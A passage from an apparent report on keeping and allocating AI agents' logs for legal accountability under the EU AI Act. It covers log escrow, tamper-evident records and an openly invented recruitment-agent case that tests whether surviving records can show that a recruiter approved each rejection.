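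Copying the log after an incident costs least and exposes the fewest people's data. But the vendor could alter the log or let it expire before it is copied. METR could not rule out such changes to the records it received from OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept those records in a hash chain and an outside witness had stored the fingerprints in July, METR could have checked for later changes.

The release conditions need as much care as the technology. If the vendor has to consent to every release, the custodian adds little beyond safe storage. But if any complaint can trigger a release, an applicant or competitor could use the process to read other people's data. The contract could give the vendor five working days to object, let an arbitrator decide, and require the custodian to preserve the log in the meantime. An authority with legal power to demand the log should not have to wait for the arbitrator.

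To make the custodian less dependent on the vendor, the employer could pay half the fee, and the contract could require both companies' consent to replace the custodian. The contract should also require the custodian to tell the employer at once about any missed deposit, since the vendor could otherwise stop sending entries months before anyone asked for them.

A vendor that deposits its log with a custodian remains legally responsible for it. The SEC takes this position for broker-dealers that store their records with an outside company. The AI Act does not mention escrow, but a vendor that can still retrieve and delete its deposited log would normally control it under the working definition used earlier. The vendor would then have to make sure the log is kept for at least six months.

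### Working systems and paper proposals

| Proposal | What exists | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Halo-record | Free software | Mostly trials by engineers and security researchers |
| *The Agent Record* | A running log service and software for witnesses | More than 600 agents in one community |
| Sello | Published software | Laptop tests; no participating services |
| AEGIS | Published software | The author's own tests |
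| Sello receipts that a regulator can decrypt | A short description | None |
| Escrow of agent logs on the terms above | A suggested design | None |
| Third-party and officer promises under Rule 17a-4 | A binding SEC rule | Required of broker-dealers that keep electronic records |

No developer of these agent-log systems reports that a court, regulator or arbitrator has relied on one in a dispute. *The Agent Record* has a running service, but no independent team has yet rebuilt its checking software from the specification. Two outside reviewers each found a serious fault in that software within a day. The project later found that the software could accept forged proofs for logs with more than about four billion entries. Its developers fixed these faults, but a company should commission its own review before relying on such a young system for evidence.

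Giving a regulator its own copy of each Sello receipt is an attractive idea, but nobody has built it. The calendar company would encrypt each receipt for both the employer and the regulator, so the regulator could read it without the employer's help. This would prevent an employer from hiding a receipt, but it would also give the regulator standing access to records of people it has no reason to investigate. Since receipts contain hashes instead of the original requests, the regulator might still need the vendor's log to learn which applicant a receipt concerned.

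Rule 17a-4 has the longest history of these arrangements, but it does not prove that an outsider can force a reluctant company to disclose its records. When the SEC explained the 2022 change, it discussed security, cost of access and firms' preferences, but cited no case in which a designated third party had to produce records because a broker-dealer refused.

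## A worked allocation and a test of it

The following case is invented and set in 2028. A large employer in the EU rents a recruitment agent from a vendor, which hosts the agent's software and calls another company's model through an API. The agent reads applications from an applicant database, which the employer rents from a fourth company. It scores each application and recommends inviting or rejecting the candidate. A recruiter approves the recommendation in the agent's web interface, and the database company's software then emails the candidate.

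The vendor first sold the agent in January 2028, so the AI Act's logging duties cover it from the start. The vendor and the model provider are unrelated, so a national authority supervises both the vendor and the employer. We also assume that national law gives rejected candidates 12 months to bring a discrimination claim.

### Who keeps which record

In the table, (C) marks a cell, or an item within a cell, that rests on contract alone. The article numbers refer to the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it.

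| Record | Generator | Keeper | Period | Permitted readers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and any reasoning text that the model returns | Vendor's software | Vendor | Six months for each entry | Authority; vendor's engineers (C); employer's complaints lawyer (C) | Articles 19 and 21 |
| Requests to the database and its replies | Vendor's software | Vendor | Six months for each entry | Authority; vendor's engineers (C); employer's complaints lawyer (C) | Articles 19 and 21 |
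| Approval, stored as the word "approved" and a time | Vendor's software | Vendor | Six months for each entry | Authority; employer's complaints lawyer (C) | Articles 19 and 21 |
| Daily decision record: application number, score, recommendation, approval entry and version of the hiring criteria | Vendor's software | Employer, which receives an export (C) | 12 months | Authority; employer's complaints lawyer | Article 26(6) for six months, then the defence of legal claims |
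| List of model and system prompt versions, in the technical documentation | Vendor | Vendor | Ten years after the agent went on sale | Authority | Article 18 |
| Application and CV | Candidate | Employer, in the rented database | 12 months | Authority; recruiters for that vacancy | Data protection law, for hiring and then for legal claims |
| Copy of prompts and outputs for abuse checks | Model provider | Model provider (C) | Up to 30 days (C) | Model provider's reviewers (C) | API terms (C) |
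| Reasoning text that the model does not return | Model provider | Nobody | None | Nobody | None |
| Agent's calls to the database, and emails to candidates | Database company | Database company (C) | 90 days (C) | Employer (C) | Database contract (C) |

The model provider and the database company have the least at stake in a candidate's complaint, so their records are valuable evidence. But they keep those records only under contract and for the shortest periods.

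The 30 days match OpenAI's default maximum for abuse-monitoring logs.

### Volume and cost

Assume that the employer receives 20,000 applications a month, that the agent makes 12 model calls for each, and that the prompt and output of one call take up 60 kilobytes:

- 20,000 applications × 12 calls = 240,000 calls a month
- 240,000 calls × 60 kilobytes = 14.4 gigabytes a month
- 14.4 gigabytes × 6 months = 86.4 gigabytes

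Storing the full six months of text would cost the vendor about $2.59 a month, assuming a price of US$0.03 per gigabyte a month. The vendor should replace that price with its supplier's current quote and add the cost of backups and search. Even at ten times the price, storage would cost about $26 a month, so cost is a weak reason for deleting this log early. The better reason is that somebody has to protect the text of 120,000 applications for as long as the log is kept.

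The vendor can shrink the log without losing evidence. If 40 of the 60 kilobytes in each call are the same application text, the vendor can store that text once and refer to it in all 12 calls. Each application then takes up 280 kilobytes instead of 720, and six months of logs take up 33.6 gigabytes. The employer's daily decision record is much smaller, at two kilobytes per application, or less than half a gigabyte a year.

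### A test for the surviving records

The vendor and the employer could follow every row of the table and still be unable to answer a candidate's complaint. They therefore need to test the allocation against the questions an authority is likely to ask.

Yuqiang Wang (2026) proposes a suitable test in *Can ODRL Compliance Be Determined from Logs?* ODRL is a language for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties that apply to data and other assets. The test considers every possible history and the records each would have left. The records pass if every history consistent with them leads to the same verdict on compliance.

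Let *O*(*h*) be the records that survive from history *h* on the date of the request, and let *Q*(*h*) be the verdict, "complied" or "did not comply". The records determine the verdict if, for any two histories *a* and *b*, *Q*(*a*) = *Q*(*b*) whenever *O*(*a*) = *O*(*b*). One pair of histories with the same records but different verdicts is enough to fail the test.

Wang points out that an investigator needs to reconstruct only enough of what happened to separate compliant histories from non-compliant ones. Records that prove a violation also pass the test, so it does not favour the company.

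Wang's position paper has no experiments, and its example is an agent that uses a licensed dataset, but its definition does not depend on the subject. Zhao proves a similar result for claims about agents. If two possible histories leave the same records and the claim is true in only one of them, a sound method must return "undecidable".

Listing the possible histories is the hard part. A tester who does not know that the software can approve a rejection by itself will leave that history out, and the allocation will pass when it should fail. The vendor's engineers should therefore help write the list.

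### A request on 9 June

The agent recommends rejecting a candidate, who receives the rejection on 1 March. The candidate complains to the authority, which asks the vendor and the employer for the record on 9 June, day 100. The authority wants to check three rules in the vendor's instructions for use, which the employer has to follow:

- The agent must receive the complete application.
- The agent must use the criteria that the employer approved for the vacancy.
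- A recruiter must approve each rejection before the candidate receives it.

The model provider's copy was gone by 31 March, 70 days ago, and the database company deleted its record on 30 May. The answer therefore depends on what the vendor and the employer captured.

The first two rules pass the test. The vendor still has the prompts, so the authority can compare them with the CV in the database and see whether a page is missing. The decision record identifies the version of the criteria, which the authority can compare with the version in the employer's vacancy file.

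The third rule fails. The vendor's software has a setting that approves a recommendation automatically if no recruiter responds within two days. Nobody at the employer remembers whether the setting was on in March, and the vendor kept no history of it. At least two histories fit the records:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on 1 March | A recruiter read the recommendation and approved it at 14:02. | No recruiter opened the recommendation, and the software approved it at 14:02. |
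| Entry in the vendor's log | "Approved", 14:02 | "Approved", 14:02 |
| Rejection email in the candidate's inbox | 14:03 | 14:03 |
| Did the employer follow the rule? | Yes | No |

The missing field is the approver's identity. Without it, the vendor cannot show whether a person made the decision, even though it has 720 kilobytes of text about this candidate. Nian and colleagues' warning about missing fields applies here, and Wang adds that a bare decision flag may not distinguish a valid decision from a forged or outdated one.

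The vendor can reply that Article 12 expressly requires this field only for remote biometric identification.

The employer could have found the gap before the agent went live. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026), a study of how to test agents' memory, uses a method that would work here. A tester takes one history, changes a hidden detail to create a second valid history with a different answer, and runs the same software on both. If the visible records are byte-for-byte identical, a reader cannot tell from them which answer is correct. In the recruitment case, the tester would process the same invented application twice on a test system with a fixed clock, once with a recruiter's approval and once with the automatic approval, and compare the exports.

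### Moving the approval record

The simplest repair is for the vendor to add the approver's name to its own log. That would distinguish the two histories if the software filled in the field correctly. But software that stores an automatic approval as "approved" might also insert the name of the recruiter assigned to the vacancy. This third history would leave the same entry as a real approval, and the rule would fail the test again.

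A dated record of the vendor's settings would rule out history B if it showed that automatic approval was off on 1 March. If automatic approval was on, the authority still would not know which rejections the setting had affected. Zhao draws the same distinction between what an agent could do, which a configuration can show, and what it did, which only a record of the run can show.

A stronger fix is to have the database company generate and keep the record. Recruiters approve rejections in the applicant database instead of the agent's interface, and the company's software sends no rejection without an approval.

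| | Original allocation | New allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Vendor's software | Database company's software |
| Fields | "Approved" and a time | Recruiter's account, application number, outcome, version of the recommendation and time |
| Keeper | Vendor | Database company (C), with a daily copy to the employer (C) |
| Period | Six months | 12 months (C) |
| Readers | Authority; employer's complaints lawyer (C) | Authority; employer's complaints lawyer (C) |
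| Basis | Articles 19 and 21 | Database contract (C) |

The new fields identify the approver and connect the approval to one rejection. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record needs the type of each event and the relation between events. Without the relation, a record could show an approval and a rejection but not whether the approval was valid for that rejection when the email went out.

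Neither the vendor nor the employer writes the new record, so neither can change an entry at the source to help itself. Zhao recommends a second writer like this for every class of consequential action, and cites a preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into agents' logs. A log kept outside the agent's own software flagged all 28, while a hash chain over the log kept by that software flagged none. The database company supplies the employer, so it is less independent than a court-appointed expert, but it gains little from inventing an approval.

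The extra check should not slow down hiring noticeably. In a prototype by Nian and colleagues, checking an action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

However, the new record has a weaker legal basis. Article 19 of the Act required the vendor to keep the old entry, while the database company keeps the new one only because the employer pays it to. If that contract ends or the company fails, the employer needs its daily copy. The vendor must still keep any approval data its own software generates.

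Proving that an approval is missing takes more care than proving that one was recorded. If a fault let a rejection through without approval, the database log would prove this only if it was complete for the relevant period, which a search result for one candidate does not show. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* accepts an unbroken series of entries from the start of a log to a point after the date in question, if the entries are in chronological order. The database company could number its approvals consecutively and give the authority the numbers and times without the other candidates' names.

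Even the new record cannot show that the recruiter read the CV before approving the rejection, or that nobody else was using the recruiter's account. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* describes an adequate record as providing "legibility, not truthfulness". The candidate's complaint may also go beyond the three rules. To find out whether the agent discriminated, the authority would have to compare how the agent treated many candidates.

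### A request on 9 October

Now suppose the authority's first request arrives on 9 October, day 222. The vendor deleted its log of the candidate's application 38 days earlier, on 1 September, when the six-month minimum ended. The employer still has the application and its own decision record. Under the new allocation, the employer and the database company also have the approval.

| Rule | 9 June, original | 9 June, new | 9 October, original | 9 October, new |
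|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete application | Settled | Settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Approved criteria | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Recruiter's approval | Not settled | Settled | Not settled | Settled |
| Share of rules settled | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The last row uses a measure from Nian and colleagues, the fraction of rules that an auditor can decide from the record. The measure gives every rule equal weight, so the employer should also check which rules the auditor cannot decide.

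The authority should not treat the vendor's deletion as evidence that the agent missed a page of the CV. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) shows that if investigators never count a missing record as proof that something did not happen, removing records can make a verdict unknown but cannot reverse it. The paper's method also stores each verdict with the records used to reach it. An authority that settled the first rule in June should store its verdict the same way, because nobody could repeat the check in October.

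The vendor and the employer have several ways to settle the first rule in October as well:

- The vendor could keep the full text for 12 months. At the assumed price, 172.8 gigabytes would cost about $5.18 a month, but the log would then contain text from 240,000 applications.
- The vendor could add two numbers to the daily decision record, the pages in the application and the pages that reached the model. They would reveal a missing page, though not a page that the software had garbled.
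- The employer could ask for a legal hold as soon as it hears of a complaint. This works only if the complaint reaches it before 1 September.

The page counts are the best default because they add almost nothing to the log's size or to the personal data in it. The vendor should still get legal advice on its six-month schedule, since candidates have 12 months to bring a claim.

Zhao has not tested the method on real systems, but suggests a way to do so. Testers create known violations with complete records, delete some fields or whole records, and then count the method's correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers and false accusations. The employer could try this before launch with 20 invented applications, half approved by a recruiter and half by the automatic setting. A colleague who does not know which are which would then try to sort them using only the records that would still exist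 in October.
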